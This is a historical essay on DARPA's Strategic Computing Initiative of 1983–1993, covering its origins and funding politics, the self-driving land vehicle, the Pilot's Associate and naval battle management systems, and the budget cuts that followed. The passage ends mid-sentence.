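# DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, 1983–1993: promises and results

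## How Japan's Fifth Generation project helped DARPA launch Strategic Computing, 1981–1983

Strategic Computing was an American military research programme that ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost about $1 billion. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky research for the US military, wanted it to produce "machine intelligence", the programme's term for computers with human-like abilities to see, understand language, plan and reason. DARPA paid for work on chips, computer architecture and artificial intelligence (AI) software, and offered each of the armed services a system to demonstrate the results: a self-driving reconnaissance vehicle for the army, an electronic assistant for air force pilots and a battle management system for the navy. Congress approved the money in December 1983, amid alarm over a Japanese government project to build a "fifth generation" of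 computers. Strategic Computing has been known ever since as the American answer to Japan, a reputation it only partly deserves.

### DARPA and the promise of expert systems

President Eisenhower set up DARPA, originally called ARPA, after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957. By 1981 it had 147 staff and a budget of $576 million. About half the staff were programme managers, who chose lines of research and paid universities and companies to pursue them. Its computing branch, the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO), had steadily funded a few university centres since the 1960s, including MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. Computer science received only about a tenth of DARPA's money, according to Mark Stefik's *Strategic Computing at DARPA* (1985), but this made the agency the largest single funder of the subject in the United States.

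DARPA's early funding for AI came with few conditions. Project MAC, which developed shared use of large computers at MIT, spent roughly a third of its $2.3 million a year on AI with hardly any specific objectives, according to *DARPA's Impact on AI* (2020). George Heilmeier, who became DARPA's director in 1975, was stricter and wanted to know what the military would get from the research. Robert Kahn, a pioneer of computer networking, took over IPTO in 1979 and won back some of the funding that AI had lost, but he wanted much more.

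Much of the optimism of those years rested on the expert system, a program that applies if-then rules taken from human experts to problems in one field. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers wrote in the 1970s, held several hundred such rules about bacterial infections. A separate part of the program, the inference engine, chained the rules together, using the conclusion of one as a condition of the next, until it could name a likely infection and recommend a drug. Because the rules were separate from the engine, a programmer could in principle replace the medical rules with rules about another subject, such as naval tactics. Nilsson (2013), in *DARPA's Strategic Computing Program*, wrote that by the early 1980s expert systems were showing great promise, as were programs for images, speech and ordinary language.

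Laboratory systems were still far from what the military needed. *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984), by the Pentagon's Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, said that a laboratory demonstration might need 100 rules and have a day to answer, while a life-or-death use might need 10,000 rules and an answer within a second. It added that extracting those rules from human experts could cost more than the rest of the system.

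Accounts differ on how highly the same board had rated AI in 1981. Salisbury (2020), in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*, writes that the board ranked it second on its list of technologies that could transform American weapons. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, the programme's principal historians, write that the board ranked machine intelligence eighth of seventeen, with fast military chips first.

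### Japan as a rationale and as a sales argument

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry unveiled the Fifth Generation project in the autumn of 1981 and ran it from 1982 to 1992. Its engineers set out to build computers with many processors working in parallel, which would solve problems by logical inference rather than arithmetic. They hoped these machines would eventually converse with people and translate between languages. They used logic programming, in which the programmer states facts and rules and the machine searches for a proof. The ministry spent more than ¥50 billion, about $400 million at the 1992 exchange rate. By the end, the researchers had built parallel machines that ran logic programs, but few customers wanted them, and ordinary workstations had become fast and cheap. The researchers had not built a computer that could converse and translate as planned.

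Kahn had domestic reasons for proposing a large computing programme to DARPA's new director, Robert Cooper, in autumn 1981, although the timing has made the proposal look like a response to Japan's Fifth Generation project, announced that same autumn. He thought that tight budgets in the 1970s had left American laboratories with more good people and ideas than money, and that microelectronics, computer architecture and AI were all ready for a major effort. Cooper, an electrical engineer who had run NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, liked the proposal because he wanted university research to reach industry. He believed that the Japanese cared mainly about machine translation and had chosen a poor technical approach, and he came to think that their project was not a major threat.

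The two men toured the country to gauge opinion. Michael Dertouzos, who headed MIT's computer science laboratory, was already raising the alarm about Japan. Company executives were unenthusiastic, and Cooper concluded that they had no vision. That was hardly fair, since American firms were then organising their own research consortia to meet Japanese competition, the largest of which, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, opened in 1983. The companies more likely disliked the idea of government managing long-range research for them.

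Kahn nonetheless cited Japan as the rationale when he first put his plan on paper in September 1982. He proposed six years of new spending, rising to $225 million in fiscal 1988 and totalling between $648 million and $730 million. He argued that the Japanese had overtaken the United States in memory chips within a decade and now meant to outspend it fivefold on AI, which he called "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field". In a fuller draft of May 1983, he instead named the Soviet Union as the outside stimulus, although he still described the work as a fifth-generation activity. The same three fields remained at the centre of the plan, so its content did not depend on either country.

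In 1983 Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford expert-systems researcher with DARPA funding, published *The Fifth Generation* with the writer Pamela McCorduck, warning that Japan was about to take over another American invention. Many of his colleagues laughed at him, but legislators took the warning seriously. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, scolded Cooper for DARPA's apparent indifference to the Japanese threat and urged him to ask for substantially more than the $50 million he wanted for the first year. Cooper and Kahn had been to Japan and judged its researchers to be far behind, but Cooper still used the threat to argue for the program. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies", he said later, and he claimed to have made the trip partly to collect material for that argument.

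### Reagan's defence budget and "Star Wars"

Japan's project gave DARPA an argument for more funding, and the Reagan administration's military buildup supplied the money. President Carter had left a proposal to raise the 1982 defence budget by $26.4 billion, and President Reagan asked for another $32.6 billion. Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon's head of research, told Cooper, his friend and subordinate, that defence spending would double within five years. The administration wanted technology that the Soviet Union could not match and, according to Salisbury, also liked projects that would energise private industry. A computing programme suited it on both counts.

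The connection with Reagan's missile-defence plan is less clear. On 23 March 1983 the president proposed shooting down Soviet nuclear missiles in flight, a plan that became the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars". DARPA announced Strategic Computing to Congress about three weeks later, and Cooper said he had named both programmes. DARPA's published plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), gave missile defence as an extreme example of a task that would have to rely almost completely on automation. In 1984 the agency handed the missile-defence office its research on gallium arsenide, a chip material that withstands the radiation pulse of a nuclear explosion better than silicon.

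Chris Hables Gray argued in 1988 that the software to manage a space-based defence was conceptually, if not administratively, part of Strategic Computing. Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s* reports both his claim and the denials of the people who ran the programme. The dates support the denials, at least on the question of origin, because Kahn finished his first proposal six months before Reagan's speech. Cooper also thought that missile defence would not work, and he moved some $300 million of DARPA's missile-defence research out of the agency. But missile defence needed very fast, very reliable computing, and Cooper linked the two programmes more than once before Congress, so outsiders had reason to suspect a common purpose.

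### Kahn, Cooper and the quarrel over applications

Kahn and Cooper agreed that the research deserved funding and would lead to military uses. They disagreed about whether anyone could predict what those uses would be and when they would arrive.

Kahn wanted to build what he called the technology base (chips, architectures and AI software) and let uses emerge, an approach economists call technology push. He liked to say that asking for results in advance was like asking the explorers Lewis and Clark to describe the country they were about to cross. He expected research to show that some approaches worked and others didn't, and thought a sensible funder would change plans accordingly. Cooper asked the questions he expected from Congress, such as why the programme needed $700 million rather than $600 million and how anyone would know whether it was succeeding. He wanted named military systems,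 with dates and intermediate tests. He believed in technology pull, in which the needs of a demanding application drive the research.

Kahn's colleagues complained that this was how to run a moon landing. NASA's engineers had known in 1961 roughly what a lunar rocket involved and could work backwards from the goal to a schedule, but nobody knew which route would lead to a machine that could see. Managers who aimed everything at one fixed result might also miss other useful discoveries. Yet Kahn had no good explanation of how a manager who refused to set milestones would recognise a dead end. The politics were also against him. *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, the Good Science Project's later study of DARPA's military customers, describes the period as one in which Washington expected the agency to justify itself.

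Kahn made concessions to Cooper over successive drafts of the plan. In September 1982 he listed AI under "generic applications", describing his own research in Cooper's vocabulary, and expected only one or two actual military systems to get far in six years. Cooper asked for a stronger version after sympathetic members of Congress advised that a request for hundreds of millions of dollars would need a clear, hard-hitting case. The May 1983 draft described a ten-year engineering programme in two phases and named a pilot's assistant, a battle management system and an underwater vehicle as applications. But Kahn budgeted only $130.5 million of the first phase's $689 million for applications.

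Cooper decided that Kahn would never write a plan that Cooper could sell. When Kahn went into hospital for surgery in the late summer of 1983, Cooper gave the job to Lynn Conway, who had just joined DARPA from Xerox PARC, the company's research centre in Palo Alto. Conway was known for turning another scientist's ideas about chip design into a method that students could learn. She and a small team rewrote the plan from scratch at a contractor's offices in Virginia. When Kahn returned, he found the new version "punchy" and "inflammatory". He agreed to supply the missing timetables on condition that the document named no author, and he asked experts around the country to forecast where their fields could be in five or ten years with enough money.

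### The plan of 28 October 1983

The finished plan combined Kahn's and Cooper's views in two diagrams. Kahn's was a pyramid with infrastructure, such as networks and research computers, at the bottom. The layers above it were, in order, microelectronics, computer architecture, intelligent functions (vision, speech, natural language and expert systems), military applications and, at the top, the general goal of a broad base of machine intelligence technology. Cooper's was a set of timelines from 1984 to 1993, one for each part of the programme, with milestones and demonstrations.

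The text now put the applications first. A self-driving vehicle would set requirements for vision, a pilot's assistant for speech, and a battle management system for natural language. All three would need expert systems. These functions would determine which architectures to build, and the architectures would determine which chips to make. DARPA illustrated the military need with the example of a radar from a recent conflict. Four aircraft approached it in a group and then split up in different directions. The radar jittered around the middle of the group until it had lost them all, and programmers at home needed several days to write and deliver a correction. DARPA argued that a machine that could reason would adapt in the field.

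DARPA estimated the cost at about $600 million over the first five years and gave detailed figures for three of them:

| Planned spending, $ million | Fiscal 1984 | Fiscal 1985 | Fiscal 1986 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Military applications | 6 | 15 | 27 |
| Technology base | 26 | 50 | 83 |
| Infrastructure | 16 | 27 | 36 |
| Programme support | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 50 | 95 | 150 |

The applications that were meant to drive the rest of the program would get 12 per cent of the money in the first year and 18 per cent in the third. DARPA expected their share to grow rapidly only in the late 1980s. Kahn had argued against letting applications lead, and although the plan's wording went against him, most of the early budget went to the work he favored.

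Roland and Shiman consider Kahn's pyramid and Cooper's timeline incompatible because they imply different ways of running a programme. Under Kahn's scheme, researchers produce results and managers then find uses for them. Under Cooper's, users' needs determine the research, and researchers deliver by a set date. In 1984, the manager of the self-driving vehicle had to start designing it before the vision software or the parallel computers existed. He could safely assume that both would arrive on schedule only if the research was not very ambitious. Otherwise, he had to use equipment already on the market, and the vehicle would create no demand for new technology. Kahn had conceded in an earlier draft that success depended on breakthroughs, which nobody can schedule.

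Either approach might have worked by itself, but the plan had no procedure for combining them. It did not specify who would tell the chip designers what the vehicle needed, or who would rearrange the schedule when a project fell behind. DARPA did include Kahn's view of research alongside Cooper's dates, warning that the timelines were not a closed engineering schedule and left room for new opportunities.

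### Congress, computer scientists and the critics

Congress approved the programme in the defence appropriations act that Reagan signed on 8 December 1983. The following March, Cooper asked for the planned increase from $50 million to $95 million. *Strategic Computing in Electronic News 3/19/84* (Newman, 1984) gave other AI researchers a trade-press account of his testimony. Cooper had told the House Armed Services Committee that the new machines might have up to 10,000 times the computing capability of existing hardware, and that the future military balance could depend on "superintelligent computers".

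Most computer scientists were somewhat sceptical of the claims but welcomed the funds, which added to DARPA's existing computing budget and so threatened nobody's grant. When talk at a 1985 conference turned to whether the programme was a success, one participant remarked, "We've got the money". The main organised opposition came from Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which grew out of a 1981 mailing list about nuclear war at Xerox PARC. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) describes how its members used their technical expertise to make a moral case. Three of them, Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman, published a critique of Strategic Computing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1984 and another in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the main American computing society, in February 1985.

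In the version of their argument reprinted in Computers and People (1985), Ornstein, Smith and Suchman objected to handing critical decisions to machines, not to AI research or military projects as such. DARPA reasoned that the military needed better computers because battles had become too fast for people and too unpredictable for existing computers. The three replied that there might be no way to make reliable decisions under such conditions, with computers or with humans.

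Critics of DARPA's plan drew on the record of American missile-warning systems. A rising moon, a flock of geese, a failing chip and a training tape on the wrong drive had all produced false alarms. People had stopped each one from going further because they had time to think and the common sense to doubt what they saw. The rules of an expert system could not hold that common sense. Someone giving a friend directions does not list every fallen tree or flat tyre that might get in the way, because the friend will cope. A program has only what its programmers foresaw, and foresight fails most often in war. DARPA's own radar example, which showed that a rigid program breaks when the enemy does something new, also supports the critics' argument, because even a larger set of rules has to be written in advance.

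The critics' argument was weaker when they quoted an April 1984 Senate hearing on missile defence. Senator Joseph Biden asked what would happen if the president made a mistake, and Cooper answered that technology might make that impossible. Biden replied that he did not want Cooper running the programme. The exchange reflected badly on Cooper's manner, but it concerned the Strategic Defense Initiative. The three applications in the DARPA plan were a scout vehicle, a pilot's aid and a naval planning tool, none of which would decide on nuclear war. The critics could best reply by pointing to the plan itself, in which DARPA had invoked missile defence and written of autonomous vehicles on attack missions.

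Ron Newman, who worked at Xerox, made a narrower complaint about the direction of computer science in April 1984. He objected that a programme aimed specifically at military needs undercut the old assurance that Pentagon research also served civilian industry. The moderator of the mailing list replied that earlier research on image understanding had also had military targets and had still proved useful to industry. He thought the only change was that the Pentagon had become bolder in advertising itself.

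The Defense Science Board formally endorsed the programme in December 1984, and called DARPA "absolutely right" to use three specific problems to force the technology forward. Its panel disagreed about how soon the results would come. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the software for IBM's System/360 computers, feared that the plan would waste a generation of bright young scientists on problems that were not ready for them. Robert Everett, the president of the defence research company MITRE, thought that the services needed a better understanding of their problems more than they needed more computing power, but neither man tried to stop the programme.

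*Communications of the ACM* returned to the subject in July 1985 with *Strategic computing at DARPA*, a long assessment by Stefik, who worked at PARC, where the critics' movement had begun. Finn and DuPont count him among the supporters, who saw a chance to change computer science for generations. The magazine's summary of the article called the programme ambitious and "basically sound", with perhaps too much scheduling and some problems of definition.

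## The self-driving vehicle, the Pilot's Associate and battle management: what was promised and what was built

DARPA's schedule put the most pressure on the Autonomous Land Vehicle, the self-driving scout that became the programme's showcase. Kahn had first suggested an underwater vehicle, which would have had no obstacles to avoid, but the navy already had secret research in that field. So DARPA turned to the army and a land vehicle, which was a much harder problem. Clinton Kelly, the DARPA engineer who directed the work, wanted a walking machine until colleagues persuaded him that legs would add engineering problems for little gain.

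### Targets for the land vehicle

DARPA described a vehicle that could cross up to 50 km of open country at speeds of up to 60 km/h. It would plan a route from a digital map, steer round obstacles missing from the map and check its position against landmarks. On arrival it would identify targets and report them. DARPA scaled up from laboratory experiments to estimate the computing power required:

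| | Needed for the vehicle | Available in 1983 | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rules in the navigation expert system | 6,500 | 2,000 | about 3 times |
| Rules applied per second | 7,000 | 50–100 | 70–140 times |
| Instructions per second for vision | 10–100 billion | 30–40 million | 250–3,300 times |

The computers also had to fit into 6 to 15 cubic feet, weigh no more than 200 to 500 pounds and draw less than a kilowatt. DARPA estimated that this meant cutting the size, weight and power consumption of existing machines by a factor of 10 to 10,000.

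The plan's chart for vision research gave researchers until 1987 to get the vehicle moving over smooth ground with few obstacles. Navigation by map and landmark, rough ground with dense obstacles and finally reconnaissance were to follow between 1988 and 1993. Kelly had asked experienced vision researchers for reasonable dates for the vehicle, found their answers too cautious and made them about 20 per cent more ambitious. They objected, and he settled for a schedule that he considered too easy and they still considered too hard. Ronald Ohlander, who managed DARPA's AI research, called the vehicle "a real stretch".

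In August 1984 DARPA gave the main contract, worth $10.6 million over 42 months, to Martin Marietta, an aerospace company with a test site near Denver. The University of Maryland supplied the first vision software.

### From camera image to steering command

Martin Marietta built a white fibreglass box, fourteen feet long and ten feet high, on an eight-wheeled chassis. A colour video camera on top sent separate red, green and blue images to an image processor, which combined them to bring out the features of the scene. Software then turned the result into movement in three stages:

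- **Vision** traced the edges of the road, calculated points along its centre and plotted them on a three-dimensional grid. The resulting list of coordinates was the "scene model".
- **Reasoning** compared the new scene model with earlier ones. If they agreed, it calculated a path for the vehicle. If they did not, or if no model arrived, it could make up a substitute from stored data.
- **Control** compared that path with the vehicle's actual position and heading, which it got from a gyroscopic compass and odometers, and sent corrections to the engine, steering and brakes.

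For the second demonstration, Martin Marietta added a laser scanner. A rotating mirror swept the beam across the ground ahead, and the scanner used the reflections to measure the distance to whatever the beam struck. The software combined these distances with the camera image and now represented the road as pairs of edge points.

| Date | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | Follow 1 km of nearly straight paved road, driving blind for up to a quarter of the time | 1,016 m in 1,060 seconds (about 3.5 km/h), with 870 m under visual control |
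| November 1985 | Reach 10 km/h on a straight and 3 km/h on a sharp bend, stop at a junction, turn round and return, with no blind driving | Passed, though the vehicle often behaved erratically |
| June 1986 | Follow the road with overhauled vision software | Went so well that Kelly repeated it for the press |
| Summer 1987 | Drive across country on a route the vehicle chose itself | Avoided gullies, bushes, rocks and steep slopes |
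| November 1987 | Reach 20 km/h on the road and average 10 km/h | Reached 20 km/h and averaged 14 km/h; passed plastic rubbish bins at up to 8 km/h |

The first run was at walking pace, which DARPA claimed was 100 times faster than any earlier autonomous vehicle. The vehicle produced 238 scene models during the run, about one every four and a half seconds. At the promised 60 km/h, it would have travelled about 74 metres between models. The cross-country drive of 1987 came closest to the original promise. According to Roland and Shiman, it was the first by an autonomous vehicle.

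### Why the vehicle lost the road

The vision software looked for a road by its edges and colour, but other things in the scene had edges and colours too, so a program that worked on one test could fail on the next. Tree shadows caused errors. So did dirt that heavy vehicles had carried onto the tarmac, because the program distinguished pavement from shoulder partly by the difference between asphalt and soil. In autumn the low sun glittered on polished pebbles in the road surface. Frequent repairs, needed partly because the eight-ton vehicle was breaking up the road, left dark patches of fresh asphalt.

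The shape of the ground also caused trouble. Maryland's first program, called "vanishing point", had worked in the laboratory, but outdoors it sometimes produced a road that folded back underneath itself. Its replacement, "flat earth", assumed that the road was perfectly level. A single camera gives the direction of a point but not its distance. On level ground, however, the distance can be calculated from the camera's height *h*, because a road edge at an angle θ below the horizontal is *h*/tan θ ahead. From 3 metres up, an edge 10 degrees down is 17 metres away. But if the vehicle's nose dips by 2 degrees, the same edge appears only 8 degrees down, and the program places it 21 metres away.

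A third program, "hill and dale", modelled the road in three dimensions and coped with uneven ground but failed on bends. The fourth, "zero bank", handled bends but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers, so Martin Marietta postponed it to the second phase of the contract. The company's engineers had hoped for one method that would work on any road. Carnegie Mellon's researchers, working on the same problem, were still reporting in 1991 that no single vision system could do that.

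### Deadlines and the end of the project

Late in 1984 DARPA added the May 1985 demonstration, six months ahead of the first one it had planned, perhaps to have something to show at congressional budget hearings. It later added a yearly preview of each main demonstration. Kelly issued news releases and invited reporters, which made failure even more damaging. Martin Marietta ran more than 400 tests in the two months before one demonstration, and the vehicle's engine had worn out before the end of 1986.

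Martin Marietta could not risk using experimental parts on such a schedule, and few were available at first. MIT received its contract for vision software only in August 1985, three months after the first run. The company therefore bought ordinary Intel computer boards and an existing image processor that its makers could deliver at once. It also accepted software that did just enough to pass. One contractor's obstacle-avoidance program worked only on roads, so the company could not test it in a car park.

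DARPA had also promised university researchers that they could try out their ideas on the vehicle. But the engineers in Denver had little time for experiments that might not help with the next demonstration. Their computers did not run Unix, the operating system that academics used, and had no connection to the ARPANET, the research network, until at least late 1987. Chuck Thorpe, who led Carnegie Mellon's work on road following, feared that DARPA would sacrifice the programme's scientific goals "in favor of engineering and demos".

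The work went better from the summer of 1986. Carnegie Mellon sent Martin Marietta software for planning paths and detecting obstacles, and in 1987 the vehicle received a Warp, a parallel computer that the university had developed with Strategic Computing money, but by then little time was left. The last demonstration took place on 5 November 1987, and the next day a panel of officials and researchers came to Denver to review the project. Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher at Carnegie Mellon, praised the company's work but called the project "too much demo-driven". He argued that the project's engineers spent much of their effort "shopping" for existing techniques to assemble for the next show, and that the demonstration dates were set without regard to what the research could deliver.

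DARPA quietly dropped the milestones and kept the vehicle as a test bed. Few researchers wanted to drive it, and most preferred to take its recorded images home. The first phase had cost more than $13 million, and the test bed would need another $3 million to $4 million a year. The army had no requirement for a robot scout and felt it had little at stake in the project. One officer complained that a huge, slow, white vehicle would make an easy target, although it was only an experiment. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988, days after Kelly left the agency.

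### Carnegie Mellon's Navlab

Ohlander had foreseen that the demonstrations would crowd out research, so he paid Carnegie Mellon to run a smaller vehicle. Its first robot, Terregator, sometimes mistook tree trunks for roads because their edges were sharper than those of the grey asphalt in the local park, and the researchers had to mark the road with masking tape. In May 1985 they proposed converting a Chevrolet van into a mobile laboratory, Navlab, with room for the computers and the graduate students who programmed them. They offered two vans for less than $1.2 million, but had only one after the budget cuts of 1986.

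Navlab had no speed targets. In early tests it moved at 10 centimetres a second while the researchers worked on making its vision accurate. They assumed that faster computers would come later. They could also repair a faulty program on the spot.

The largest advance came from a graduate student, Dean Pomerleau, who described a system called ALVINN in 1988. It used a neural network, a program made of layers of simple linked units. Strategic Computing's planners had put little faith in such networks. Pomerleau trained his on about 1,200 simulated road images rather than writing rules for recognising the edges of a road. Training adjusted the strength of the links until the network produced the right steering direction for each image. At first ALVINN drove about as well as Carnegie Mellon's hand-written programs, but it used the on-board computers very efficiently, and by 1990 Pomerleau was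 ready to take it onto the Pennsylvania Turnpike.

In 1995 a later Navlab steered itself for 98 per cent of a journey from Washington to San Diego. Its software, RALPH, combined parts of ALVINN's approach with an explicit model of the road. According to the Good Science Project, it failed on new, unmarked asphalt at night in Kansas.

The land vehicle was the clearest test of Cooper's theory of technology pull, and historians disagree about the result. Roland and Shiman conclude that the vehicle stifled new technology and used up money that researchers could have spent better. The Good Science Project credits it with an "extreme pull", since the yearly budget for vision research rose from $2–3 million to $8–9 million and DARPA moved the work to Carnegie Mellon when Martin Marietta fell short. But that money came with Strategic Computing as a whole, and Navlab succeeded partly because it was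 free of the Denver timetable. Navlab itself is better evidence for pull, because driving a real van outdoors showed the researchers which of their ideas failed, and they did not need fixed dates to learn from it.

### The Pilot's Associate

DARPA offered the air force an electronic crew member that would take over routine chores, notice the first signs of a fault and advise on tactics. Each pilot would train his own associate. If a wing were damaged, for example, the associate might reset the controls to the sensitivity its pilot preferred, and associates in different aircraft would exchange some of what they had learned. DARPA expected monitoring the basic flight systems alone to require several thousand rules, and expected that the computer would have to process rules perhaps 100 times faster than existing computers did. It planned to test the system in simulators and then in research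 aircraft, and finally to compare pilots' combat performance with and without it.

The air force took over most of the planning at its laboratories in Dayton, Ohio. Banks and Lizza (1991), two of the air force officers responsible for the design, describe it in *Pilot's Associate*. It consisted of five cooperating expert systems. One assessed the tactical situation, another assessed the condition of the aircraft, two planned the mission and the tactics, and the fifth handled communication with the pilot.

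Work on the system itself began in 1986. DARPA gave Lockheed $13.2 million to develop a version for air combat and McDonnell Aircraft $8.8 million to develop one for attacking ground targets. Both companies agreed to pay half the development costs because they hoped the experience would help them win the contract for the air force's next fighter.

In March 1988 Lockheed's version dealt with a stuck fuel valve in a simulated flight, drew up a new mission plan, advised the pilot on evasive action and released flares. It took 180 minutes to process 30 minutes of flight. The air force was not worried, because it had expected faster computers to bring the system up to real time. After a second successful demonstration in November 1989, in which the system also reasoned from imperfect sensor data, the air force continued working towards a version that could fly.

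The Pilot's Associate never entered service. Its separate expert systems sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice because each pursued its own objective. Lockheed's engineers made progress on this with a "plan and goal graph", which helped the system infer what the pilot was trying to do and fit its advice to that. But they could not get it to recognise certain enemy manoeuvres reliably and predict where the aircraft would end up. By about 1991 it was clear the project would not produce a usable system.

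Banks and Lizza wrote that the project "often needed nonexistent technology to implement the design", and listed reasoning under uncertainty, models of pilot behaviour and methods of checking expert systems among the gaps. They presented this as a success for technology pull, because researchers learned what was missing. That fairly describes what the air force learned, but DARPA had promised that a demanding application would also lead to the creation of the missing technology. The army later took up the idea for helicopters. *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* describes the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate as a five-year, $80 million contract and the army's largest research and development commitment at the time.

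### Battle management

The navy's system had the most ambitious reasoning tasks of the three. DARPA wanted it to build a picture of the battle from uncertain reports and suggest the enemy's possible intentions, ranked by likelihood. It would then propose courses of action, simulate each one at high speed, explain the probable results to the commander and write the orders for whichever he chose. After each phase of the fighting, it would revise its own rules. DARPA estimated that this would take 20,000 rules and 10 billion instructions a second, plus another billion or so to understand ordinary English.

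DARPA split the work into separate projects. The shipboard project continued research that Allen Newell, a founder of AI, and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon had begun in the 1970s, and its plan drew on existing work aboard the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson*. When a colleague asked Newell how much AI his earlier shipboard system contained, he answered "none". The new version was to include an expert system that recognised threats to a carrier group, and a program that turned officers' answers to its questions into rules.

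The navy installed a prototype on a ship in early 1986 and found it useful in fleet exercises. It took an improved version on a six-month cruise later that year, but the system still could not keep up with events in real time. Most of the Carnegie Mellon researchers had no security clearance. They worked with invented data, handed over new software twice a year and waited to hear how it had performed. DARPA also started a version for the army, AirLand Battle Management, which Lieutenant Colonel Russell Frew was running by 1987.

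The other naval project, at the headquarters of the Pacific Fleet in Pearl Harbor, was to have five expert systems, covering tasks from tracking the readiness of ships to planning strategy for a theatre of war. Its developers set up a test bed near the operations centre and fed it the same data that the headquarters received, but kept it isolated so that a mistake could not affect real ships. Naval officers tried out each version and told the programmers what to change. The first of the five, the Force Requirements Expert System (FRESH), arrived in June 1986 and cost about $10 million to develop.

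FRESH helped the staff decide which ships to send where. When a ship reported a breakdown or a shortage of trained crew, it included numerical ratings of its readiness. FRESH compared these ratings with limits the staff had set, raised an alert if the ship fell short, and could search for a replacement able to do the same job. The Good Science Project reports that by 1987 the fleet system had cut some tasks from 15 hours to as little as 90 minutes.

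Sherwood, a naval supply officer, saw FRESH in use while studying whether the Atlantic Fleet could adopt it. His *System Input/Output Changes Required to Export the Force Requirements Expert System (FRESH)* (1988) confirms that updates and decisions about damaged or defective ships, which had taken several hours by hand, now took minutes. FRESH handled hypothetical questions best, such as which ship could replace a cruiser that was unable to sail. But he described its operational use in March 1988 as "very limited". The daily alert showed that a ship was unfit but not why. To produce long-range schedules, FRESH first needed quarterly ones that officers might take weeks or months to prepare by hand, and the long-range schedules were then based on the assumption that escorts would always sail with the same carrier.

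FRESH's data were worse than its reasoning. Its database listed every ship in a class as having the same equipment as the first one built. The navy's parts centre believed that within five years of the start of construction, at most half the equipment would still be common to the class. Sherwood also found duplicated, missing and incorrect entries, and he thought bad data would hold back the whole system until someone rebuilt the database. The navy nevertheless kept FRESH in its command centre for at least two years.

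Roland and Shiman rate the Pearl Harbor project the most successful of the original applications and credit its users. The navy set the requirements, helped pay for the work and used the test bed as though it were a finished system, so the programmers quickly learned what the staff needed. The army had done none of this for the land vehicle. FRESH's task was also much easier. It ran on full-sized computers in an office, could take minutes to produce an answer and left the decision to officers who might notice a mistake. It tracked American ships and their schedules. It did not try to guess what an enemy commander intended, which was the hardest part of what DARPA had promised the navy in 1983.

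## Budget cuts, Jack Schwartz and the end of the programme, 1985–1993

In April 1985 Kahn still hoped to raise Strategic Computing's budget above the 1983 plan, to as much as $284 million by 1991, but the programme never got even the planned amounts.

| Fiscal year | Planned in 1983, $ million | Available, $ million |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1985 | 95 | 68.2 |
| 1986 | 150 | about 104 |
| 1987 | 150 | 102.3 |
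| 1988 | 150 | 132 |

The 1986 figure leaves out $12 million that Congress reserved for a computing centre at Syracuse University. The 1988 figure, the highest in the programme's history, is doubtful because DARPA's annual report published that November gave only $115 million, with $12 million again reserved by Congress. If that is right, the programme had about $103 million to spend, and its budget was flat for three years.

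### Why the money fell short

Most of the 1985 shortfall came from the transfer of gallium arsenide and other research to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI, or "Star Wars"). Congress then cut military research, which cost DARPA $47.5 million, and in December 1985 President Reagan signed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which imposed automatic spending cuts to reduce the federal deficit. The Pentagon had to absorb half of the $11.7 billion in cuts for fiscal 1986, which had already begun. Reagan exempted military personnel and SDI, so every other defence programme had to give up more. Strategic Computing, which critics had feared would serve SDI, lost money in 1986 as a result.

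DARPA's computing offices, IPTO and the Engineering Applications Office (which ran the land vehicle), took 62 per cent of the cuts to the agency's technical offices. Their combined budget for 1986 fell from $244.5 million in January to $169.4 million in July.

The agency's new leaders also had other interests. Robert Duncan, who became director in January 1986, favoured the National Aerospace Plane, an aircraft meant to fly to the edge of space, which received $100 million in 1987. James Tegnalia, who had run DARPA until Duncan arrived, preferred weapons to computers and withheld money the agency had promised to IPTO. "I think we have too much in that area now!" he wrote when he put off a proposal for vision research at Columbia University.

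By 1987 DARPA had also added four applications to the original three, which left less money for each. One was the army's battle management system, and two others searched radar images and reconnaissance photographs for military targets. The fourth, "smart weapons", included a pilotless aircraft that would find its own way into enemy territory and bomb targets there. The programme's early critics had warned that the research on self-driving vehicles would lead to weapons of this kind.

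### Amarel's merger and his doubts about general-purpose AI

Saul Amarel, an AI researcher from Rutgers University, took over IPTO in September 1985 after DARPA promised the office $192 million. The office never received the full amount, and Amarel spent much of his two years there defending the budget it had.

Amarel believed in Strategic Computing and its applications but thought DARPA had organised it badly. Five offices shared the programme and nobody was formally in charge. The Engineering Applications Office was funding vision research for its land vehicle, while IPTO, the office responsible for vision research, was funding its own vehicle, Navlab. In spring 1986 Amarel persuaded Duncan to merge the two offices into the Information Science and Technology Office (ISTO). Amarel directed it, and Clinton Kelly became special assistant for Strategic Computing. Office directors needed Kelly's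 signature to spend the programme's money. ISTO controlled about three-quarters of the budget, and other offices kept the rest.

Amarel had a more basic doubt about the programme's goal of general-purpose AI. The 1983 planners had hoped, for example, for an expert-system "shell", an inference engine without rules that contractors could fill with knowledge about any subject. Amarel thought the right method depended on what a program's designers knew about a problem and how they represented that knowledge. A vision system built for driving would probably be useless on a factory assembly line. "There's no single universal mechanism for problem solving", he said later. He shifted attention to systems for particular tasks, and encouraged Carnegie Mellon to concentrate on Navlab and stop trying to combine software from other laboratories. In its 1987 plan for the second half of the programme, DARPA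 no longer promised a vision system that could carry out reconnaissance in changing surroundings by 1993.

The cuts of 1986 did little damage to AI. Its research budget within Strategic Computing fell from $21.5 million to $19.8 million, then rose to $22.9 million in 1987. The budget for parallel computers fell from about $40 million to $25 million and then to $20.7 million. Stephen Squires, who managed that work, chose to protect the hardware:

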